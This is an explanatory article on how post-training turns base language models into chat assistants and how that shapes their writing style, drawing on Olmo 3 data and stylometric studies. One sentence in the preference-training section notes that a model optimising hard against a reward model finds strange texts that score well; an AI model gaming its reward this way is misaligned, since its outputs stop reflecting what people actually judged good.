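# Post-training, the chat style of language models, and what it reveals of their underlying capability

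## What is a base model, and how is it made into an assistant?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, and their developers train them in two phases. In the first and longer phase, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from sources such as web pages, code and scientific papers. The result is a base model, which only continues text. The second phase, post-training, covers everything developers then do to make the base model useful, and produces the assistant that answers users' requests in a chat.

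Assistants share a recognisable writing style, and most people have never used the base models they are made from. Some people suspect that an assistant is weaker than its base model, and that the model lost some ability, or stopped showing it, when it learned this style. Judging whether this is true requires some knowledge of how each stage of training changes the model's probabilities.

### Predicting the next token

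Models work in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is always the next token in the document. To predict well across so much material, the network has to learn grammar, many facts, and the style of each kind of document, since a court judgment continues differently from a forum thread.

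To generate text, software draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. In the limit of zero temperature, the software always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can give a different answer each time, so a single answer is only one of many the model could have produced.

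The lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* show how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It wrote "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and went on to John McCain. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from that base model, replied "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006" and added the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the same fact, but the base model treated the words as the start of a list of office-holders, a reasonable guess about the document they came from, while the assistant treated them as a question.

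An assistant still only continues text, but a chat template makes the continuation a reply. The template is a fixed layout of special tokens that mark who is speaking. The *Olmo 3 7B Instruct* model card, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the exact layout for one open assistant. The system's turn comes first, with a standing instruction that describes the model as a helpful assistant, and the user's message follows. Markers open and close each of these turns. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, where the prompt ends. After post-training, the probable continuation from there is an answer, followed by a closing marker that makes the software stop. The chat window hides the markers and the system's turn from the user.

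### Instruction tuning and preference training

The term "post-training" originated at OpenAI, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The practice is slightly older. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, set the pattern with three steps. First, OpenAI trained the model to imitate good answers written by people. Next, people compared answers, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the first model to write answers that the second would score highly.

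The imitation step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by next-token prediction, but each text is now a request x in the chat template followed by a good response y, and training lowers −log p(y | x). Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that unlimited training would put all the probability on the one demonstrated response. Developers stop well before that, often after one or two passes over the data, and the trained behavior carries over to requests not in the data.

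Demonstrations have a limitation: each shows one good answer and gives no hint of which other answers would be worse. Preference training supplies that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the second network is a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a number r(x, y). Its training data are pairs in which people preferred one response to another, and the usual loss is

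−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when the preferred response scores much higher. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

A reward model is only an approximation of people's judgement, and a model that optimises hard against it will sooner or later find strange texts that score well. For this reason the objective includes a KL penalty, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the model that training started from:

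maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p_new ‖ p_base )

The expectation is over responses y drawn from the new model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( p_new(y | x) / p_base(y | x) ) over those responses. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the new model close to the old one. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, but below it always means the weight itself.) In a pipeline like InstructGPT's, p_base comes from the instruction-tuned model that reinforcement learning starts from, not from the pretrained model.

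The objective has an exact solution:

p_new(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any candidate distribution p, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of p from the solution above. The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals that solution, so no other p does better.

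Preference training reweights the outputs the base model already gives. Suppose the base model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a courteous one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the courteous answer one point higher. Training raises the courteous answer's probability to 45% if β is 0.5, and to more than 99.9% if β is 0.1. A response with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

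This fits well with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that post-training selects a style and format for abilities that come almost entirely from pretraining, but the formula does not prove it. A language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, and a reward advantage of 14β can make a one-in-a-million response as likely as the response that used to dominate. A user could fairly call that a new ability. The formula also describes an ideal optimum in which each response's probability can move freely, whereas real training takes a limited number of steps on weights that all responses share.

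Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution to express the reward of a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its base probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The model can then be trained directly on the comparison data to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

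### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with an automatic check wherever a task allows one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of checks. For mathematics, algebra software compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, a program runs test cases. For precise instructions, such as a limit on length, small functions test whether the response meets every constraint.

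The learning algorithm, a variant of GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from the reward of each. It then makes responses above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. If all the responses in a group fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. A model therefore can't learn from a problem this way until it can solve it at least occasionally, though practice on other problems may help it reach that point.

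How often is "occasionally"? The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem, with a chance p of success on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, someone who tries it once or twice will probably see only failures. In 256 attempts, the model solves it at least once about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. Pass@k is the probability of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over a benchmark's problems. To estimate this probability for each problem, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. Pass@k does not measure whether anyone could tell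 which attempt was right, and it counts lucky guesses the same as other correct answers.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Companies that sell assistants publish little about how they train them. Ai2's Olmo 3 family, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, is unusually open because Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. The figures below are for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's chat assistant.

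| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web text and code, with much synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with responses | 2,152,112 examples |
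| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 259,922 pairs |
| RLVR | Prompts with an automatic score | 171,950 prompts |

The first three stages make the base model. (Pretraining of the 32B model stopped slightly short of the full dataset, at 5.5 trillion tokens.) Three lines of models branch off from there. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without imitation or preference training. Instruction tuning for Instruct starts from the Think model's instruction-tuned checkpoint, though. In a trial on the 7B model, starting from that checkpoint raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points, and the answers contained no reasoning traces.

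Very little human feedback remains in the preference stage. Many of the pairs contain a response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and one from a very small relative with 0.6 billion parameters, on the assumption that the large model's response is better. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. Not all the rewards in the last stage are strictly verifiable, since about 50,000 of the prompts are general chat, and another language model scores the responses to those between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty from this stage to allow larger changes, and reported that training stayed stable without it. The exact solution given earlier therefore does not describe Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, although the algorithm can still reward only responses that the model has produced.

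Because the checkpoints are public, anyone can see what each stage contributes. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* model card lists scores after each stage. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from 8.2 after instruction tuning to 23.3 after preference training with DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of chat responses, the score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. The stages also narrow the range of answers, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures this narrowing at each checkpoint.

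Olmo 3 is a better guide to the kinds of training used at the largest companies than to their proportions. The first 32B Think model took about 47 days of pretraining, midtraining and extension, and about 9 days of post-training. At the largest companies, post-training now uses more computing than pretraining. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The methods have also changed. Reinforcement learning became central in 2025 with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and in 2026 several developers have trained separate specialist models for different domains, then used them all to teach a single final model.

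### Chat data in base models

The line between a base model and an assistant was never sharp, and it has blurred further. Web text collected since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 contains a good deal of assistant writing, and developers also add such material on purpose. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes about 6 billion tokens of instruction data and 8 billion tokens of reasoning traces, together roughly a seventh of the mix. Ettinger and colleagues compared an intermediate version of the mix with a version without this material. The base model trained with the material scored higher on every group of tests, including mathematics, where the average was 48.7 rather than 43.1.

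Ai2 did leave the chat template and its special tokens out of the final midtraining mix for Olmo 3. When it tried including the tokens, the base model began to emit them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because software could no longer parse the answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Olmo 3's base model has therefore seen many requests with their answers, but without the markers that are added in post-training.

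A base model can already have some assistant behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In tests from 2024, three small base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) received 100 harmful requests each and refused 48% of them on average. The chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The exact rates are less reliable than the finding that refusals were common, because the tests counted refusals by stock openings such as "I cannot". The prompts also labelled a user's turn and an assistant's turn, which encouraged the models to continue a dialogue.

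A model's "refusal direction" is the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and on harmless requests. In the same tests, adding this direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, even when the direction came from the chat model. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma eliminated most of their refusals. In those two families, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

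Leaked ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data are a plausible explanation for refusals by the Qwen and Gemma base models, whose developers have not fully disclosed that data. Such leaks cannot easily explain why the LLaMA 1 base model refused about half of the harmful requests, since its web data predate ChatGPT. However, its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version explained and moralised at length, and removing the refusal direction from the base model made no significant difference. LLaMA 1 could therefore refuse before chat training, but it seems to have learned the assistant's style of refusal later.

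## What marks the chat style, and is post-training its source?

Refusals are a small part of what assistants write, and readers recognise the same style in assistants' essays, emails and stories. Linguists would call this style a register, a variety of language suited to a situation. For example, a recipe and a phone call between friends have different purposes and audiences, so they differ in vocabulary and in how often they use pronouns, passives or past tenses.

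To identify the source of the chat style, researchers need to compare texts on the same subject by a person, a base model and the assistant made from that base model. If the base model writes much as people do and the assistant does not, post-training made the difference. Many studies compare only people with assistants, which is enough to describe the style but not to identify its source.

### Words and grammar

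In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart and colleagues compared human writing with text from base models and assistants. They took about 1,000 words from each of thousands of English texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and split each excerpt in half. They gave the first half to six models, had each write about 500 more words, and compared the results with the real second half. Four of the models were base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, are publicly available only as assistants.

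The assistants wrote dense sentences full of nouns. They used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o used the agentless passive ("the model was fitted") about half as often as people do. The Llama base models stayed closer to the human rate on all three features.

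The base models' word choice was again the closest to that of people. Both GPT-4o models used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people, and certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The assistants wrote this way despite an explicit instruction to match the style, tone and diction of the original, so their register is not just a default for when no other style is requested.

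The style is also impersonal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays people wrote alone with essays written with a model. The model-assisted essays had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and much less first-person argument from experience. Even when the models made only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

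Uniformity shows up in stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models use a smaller range of words and phrases than people do. The models produced "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the large human corpus. Assistants still differ from one another. When *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted reviews by six models according to style, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster.

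Some of these house styles appear before post-training. Reinhart and colleagues found that only the GPT-4o models used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people do, although critics often list hedging as a mark of the chat style. All four Llama models used these words less often than people do and joined clauses with "and" more often, while the GPT-4o models joined clauses this way less often. Since the Llama base models already showed both patterns, post-training can't be their original source.

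Base models don't write exactly like people either. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell each model's text from human text. A linear classifier, which weighs each feature separately, was right more than 90% of the time for the assistants and about 75% of the time for the Llama base models. A random forest, which can also use combinations of features, typically reached 93–98% and did only somewhat worse on the base models. Base models therefore use individual features at roughly human rates but combine them in ways that people don't. Repetition may explain some of this, since one text by the 8B base model contains the name "Deborah" 308 times.

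### How register analysis scores a text

Dozens of separate counts don't show what a change of style amounts to. Multi-dimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988, groups features that tend to occur together. Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of variables that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for instance, are both common in stories and both rare in contracts, so they count towards the same dimension. Biber found six:

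| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("here", "yesterday") | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in unplanned speech | Integrated |

A text's score on dimension d is a weighted sum over the features:

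score_d = Σⱼ w_dj · zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the frequency of feature j in the text, in standard deviations above or below its average in a reference corpus, and w_dj is that feature's weight on the dimension.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these scores to rank 16 models in various settings. Each model continued the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English. The benchmark takes the average difference between the human and the model continuations on each dimension, then divides it by a standard error, SE_d, calculated from the differences between the first and second halves of the human texts. That allows for the way a writer's own style drifts in the course of a text. The overall score B combines the six results:

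b_d = mean(human_d − model_d) / SE_d

B = √(b₁² + … + b₆²)

Most models shifted the texts towards informational, explicit and non-abstract writing. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent. It fits the grammatical counts above, because nominalisations count towards explicit reference in Biber's scheme.

The base model Llama 3.1 405B matched human style best. Its average shift was about as small as the shift between the two halves of a human text. The assistant made from it failed completely on some texts, whose scores cluster around −30 on the first dimension. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 did especially well on explicit reference, where most models failed. Milička and colleagues liken it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, because its training data are relatively free of text by earlier language models. A newer base model could have picked up some assistant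 style from the web.

Style depends on the prompt as well as the training. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in November 2023. The model then wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than it had written under a short instruction to continue the text. Sampling temperature had no systematic effect.

B is useful for ranking models on one corpus, but it is a poor measure of the size of a difference because standard errors shrink as a corpus grows. B also relies on averages, so a model that made every text equally bland could score well if its errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

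Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoid the second problem by using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if two sets of texts have the same distribution of features. They also object to continuation tests, because a long human opening gives the model a register to continue. Their prompts instead describe a situation, such as taking part in an online forum for short stories. They tested seven assistants in five registers, from conversation to news, and all differed from human writing. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models were not reliably closer. They left out base models, which tend not to follow such prompts, so their result can't show at which stage of training the difference arises.

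### Three continuations of the same opening

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, designed a comparison to isolate the effect of post-training. They took 100 openings of 75 to 100 tokens from each of five kinds of writing. They compared three continuations of each opening: the human author's own, one by a base model and one by the assistant made from that base model. They kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one's, because length can affect the measurements.

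They first measured verbatim overlap with an index of about 3.5 terabytes of public text, nearly all from before 2023. For each position i in a text of N words, let ℓᵢ be the length of the longest run of words that starts there and occurs somewhere in the index. Then

overlap density = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

A density of 5 means that, starting from an average position, the next five words already occur in the index in that order.

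| Kind of writing | Human | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The human scores are less informative than they look, because the index includes some of the collections that the human texts came from. The comparison between the two models is more useful, and the base model has the higher overlap in every row. Memorisation could explain part of this gap. A base model that saw an article during pretraining might recite the rest when given the opening, which would raise the overlap without making the style more human. The gap is smallest for opinion pieces, which the index covers less well. This fits the memorisation explanation, but poor coverage would also hide a real difference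 in style.

AI detectors separated assistants from base models much more sharply. Pangram, the most accurate detector tested, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, the next most accurate, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Anand and colleagues had removed broken and repetitive base-model texts beforehand. The random forest described earlier could still usually tell base-model text from human text, so Pangram and GPTZero respond to something narrower that assistants share and base models mostly lack.

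The two kinds of model received different prompts, however. The base models continued raw text, while the assistants received a request in their chat template, such as to write a news article about a given event, starting with given words. As a check, Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models the same raw text. The detection rate was still higher for the assistant, by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The chat prompt explains part of the contrast, but post-training has changed how these models write even outside a chat.

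Anand and colleagues also found that much of the style corresponds to a single direction in many models' activations.

### Em dashes and markdown

Post-training reduced the use of em dashes and markdown in Llama 3.1 8B when Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, compared the base and assistant versions on ten essay topics. Markdown is a plain-text notation that chat windows turn into headings, bold type and bullet points. The base model used four em dashes and 28 markdown features in 8,186 words, while the assistant used no em dashes and five markdown features in 9,241 words. This is the opposite of what people expect, since many readers consider em dashes and heavy formatting the surest signs of an assistant.

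This test is small, with only four em dashes, all in the base model's essays. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, that split would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The assistant's lack of em dashes is better supported, because Meta's assistants also produced none in about 40,000 words of other essays. The markdown figure is less reliable, because the same 8B assistant used 1.9 markdown features per 1,000 words in those other essays, when free to format as it liked, compared with 0.5 in this test.

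Other developers' assistants vary widely in how often they use em dashes. In essays from early 2026, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and the newer GPT-5.4 used only 1.4. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate is weak evidence about who wrote a text.

Freeburg argues that models learn from markdown to treat dashes as boundaries between units of text, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens this tendency. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test because it fits both high and low rates of em dash use. The Llama base model gives the theory little support, since the model used plenty of markdown but far fewer em dashes than the average human essayist. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can check whether post-training raised the rate in GPT-4.1 or Claude, because the companies have not released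 the base models.

### Echoing the user

In conversation, people tend to reuse each other's grammar. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) examines whether models do too, using 707 everyday English dialogues in which models had replaced one speaker from the sixth turn on. Eberstadt used a parser to break each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and counted how many rules from the human's turn recurred in the reply.

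In all eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the assistant's replies shared more grammar rules with the preceding turn than the base model's did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 16.3% to 21.7%. But the assistants' replies also contained a greater variety of rules, which makes a reply likely to match more of any turn, and they overlapped more even with turns from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt held the number of distinct rules in the reply constant, the assistants' odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than the base models', so the higher overlap does not show that post-training teaches models to imitate the user's grammar.

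By that measure, post-training made the models more like people. The base models' odds of reusing a rule were 2 to 2.5 times those of the human speakers they replaced, while the assistants' odds were only moderately higher than the humans' or indistinguishable from them. Neither comparison isolates grammatical imitation, because a reply on the same topic often needs the same constructions. Every base model's replies were also closer in meaning to the preceding turn than human replies were, and the assistant's were closer still in all eight pairs.

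*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that post-training makes replies match the user's register less, both in popular models and in models with openly published training recipes. In one example, OLMo 2 1B received a request in African American English containing "y'all". It answered in Standard English without the word, both after instruction tuning and after DPO.

### What post-training introduces, amplifies and suppresses

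Preference training reweights outputs that a model could already produce, so "introduces" here means only that the base model used a feature at roughly the human rate and the assistant does not. "Amplifies" means that the base model already exceeded the human rate and the assistant exceeds it by more.

In the open models that researchers can check, post-training is the main source of the style's grammar and vocabulary. For GPT-4o and other assistants whose base models are secret, the same conclusion is an inference from Llama. That inference is reasonable for the grammar, which Llama's assistants share, but poor for em dashes, which they don't use at all. Almost all the evidence is also in English. Milička and colleagues repeated their benchmark in Czech but found no base model that worked properly.

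| Feature | Effect of post-training | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent participial clauses and nominalisations | Introduces | Llama 3, 8B and 70B |
| Heavy use of favoured words | Introduces | Llama 3, 8B and 70B |
| Closeness in meaning to the user's last turn | Amplifies | Eight Llama and Gemma pairs |
| Reuse of the user's grammar, at equal variety of rules | Suppresses | Eight Llama and Gemma pairs |
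| Matching the user's register | Suppresses | Popular and open-recipe models |
| Em dashes and markdown | Suppresses in one small test; unknown for GPT and Claude | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Many clauses joined by "and", few softening words | Neither introduces nor removes | Llama 3, 8B and 70B |

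## How do instruction tuning and preference training produce that style?

Instruction tuning makes a model imitate example answers, so it takes on the style of whoever wrote them. Preference training then magnifies the raters' preferences, including those too slight for the raters to notice.

### Imitating a narrow set of answers

Instruction tuning raises the model's score for each token in an example answer and lowers its scores for the alternatives. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. A base model might follow a question with a bare fact, a joke or another question. If nine in ten example answers open by politely restating the question, training pushes the model towards doing so 90% of the time.

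In instruction tuning, learning to predict "Certainly!" lowers the loss as much as learning to predict an equally improbable word that states a fact, so the model learns the writers' habits along with their knowledge. Those habits vary when many people write the example answers. But developers often collect answers from existing assistants, as many already did from OpenAI's models in 2023, and a model trained on answers from a single assistant learns that assistant's style.

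### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined how much this training alters a model's writing by comparing three pairs of base models and assistants, with about 7 billion parameters per model. The assistant answered a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the assistant's chosen token.

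Across 1,000 requests, the Llama 2 base model ranked the token the assistant chose first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Tokens outside the top three made up roughly 5–8% of the text in the three pairs of base and assistant models, and most of them were stylistic. They included "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. The two models' predictions usually matched on the words that carried the facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

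These figures understate the change. The base model was always given the assistant's own opening, which had already set the style. Even 8% of a 200-token answer is 16 tokens, and any of them can change how the rest of the text goes. Ranks also don't measure probabilities, so a top-ranked token stays first even if training raises its probability from 60% to 99%.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the models' token probabilities to calculate a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, so a model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base models' branching factor was typically two to five times the assistants'. The gap could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example 12 for the base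 model and 1.2 for the assistant.

A few stylistic words may cause much of this narrowing. Yang and colleagues had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B assistant supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell towards an assistant's. The result is suggestive, but the assistant supplied words only where the base model was unsure, and settling those choices might make the rest of a text more predictable whatever its style.

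A prompt can also produce the style without any training. URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt written by Lin and colleagues, goes before every new request. It contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three example requests with answers. The answers restate the question in an engaging way, give a numbered list where useful, and end with a short summary. One declines a request for ways to torture a friend and offers sympathy and other suggestions instead.

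GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its developer's assistant. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the 4.47 of its chat version.

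The style of the examples made most of the difference. When the examples had plain answers, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18, and its replies were less than half as long. The judges were assistants and may have favoured their own style, so these scores are better evidence that a prompt can reproduce the style than that it can reproduce everything post-training adds. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need training.

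### How preference training magnifies small preferences

Preference training has no fixed set of answers to imitate. Its effect on any two responses a and b follows from the exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty:

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = [ p_base(a) / p_base(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

The reward difference is in an exponent, so small differences can have large effects. If a scores 0.1 higher than b, its advantage over b grows by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the objective itself causes the loss of variety known as mode collapse, and that a better algorithm would only reach the collapsed optimum more accurately.

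The same exponent exaggerates the views of a majority. Suppose a share q of raters prefers a to b. The reward model's loss is lowest when its reward difference equals log( q / (1 − q) ). Putting that into the formula, for two responses that were equally probable before training, gives

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a general form of this result. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, the ratio of preferences is 4 to 1. Training with β = 0.1 raises that ratio to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Only β = 1 would reproduce the 80–20 split, but developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

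The same arithmetic applies to trivial choices of style as to political questions, where the worry is more obvious. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a model trained to the optimum uses that word far more often than their preference warrants. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with DPO was asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, and both times it wrote about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father.

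Magnifying the majority preference helps when disagreement is only noise. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of this is random error. If so, a model that follows the majority makes fewer mistakes than one that copies the raters' inconsistency. But the objective doesn't distinguish such errors from real differences in taste, so training removes both.

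### Do raters prefer typical text?

If two responses earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves their ratio unchanged. Two equally good phrasings with base probabilities of 60% and 40% would stay at 60% and 40%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this rarely happens, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the raters' reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text, with a base model's log probability as the measure of how typical a response is:

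r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p_base(y | x)

(They also include a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so has no effect.) Substituting this reward into the exact solution gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

Among equally good responses the last factor is constant, so training raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β is 4, the power is 5. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the fifth power and rescaling gives the two phrasings probabilities of about 88% and 12%. A sampling temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect if it applied to whole responses. Raters who prefer typical text can thus make a model repetitive even if the reward model learns their preferences perfectly.

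Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

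The bias is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 estimated from the average corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. The power would then be 1.03 with β at 0.1, and about 1.3 with β at 0.01. On these numbers, typicality bias sharpens the distribution much less than the 60–40 example suggests.

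### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the model for several responses and the probability of each. They call this verbalized sampling. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most probable joke, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gives its most probable list, which contains some variety.

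In creative writing, verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Diversity here is one minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. When models continued the story opening "Without a goodbye", three direct requests all produced stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend's email, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

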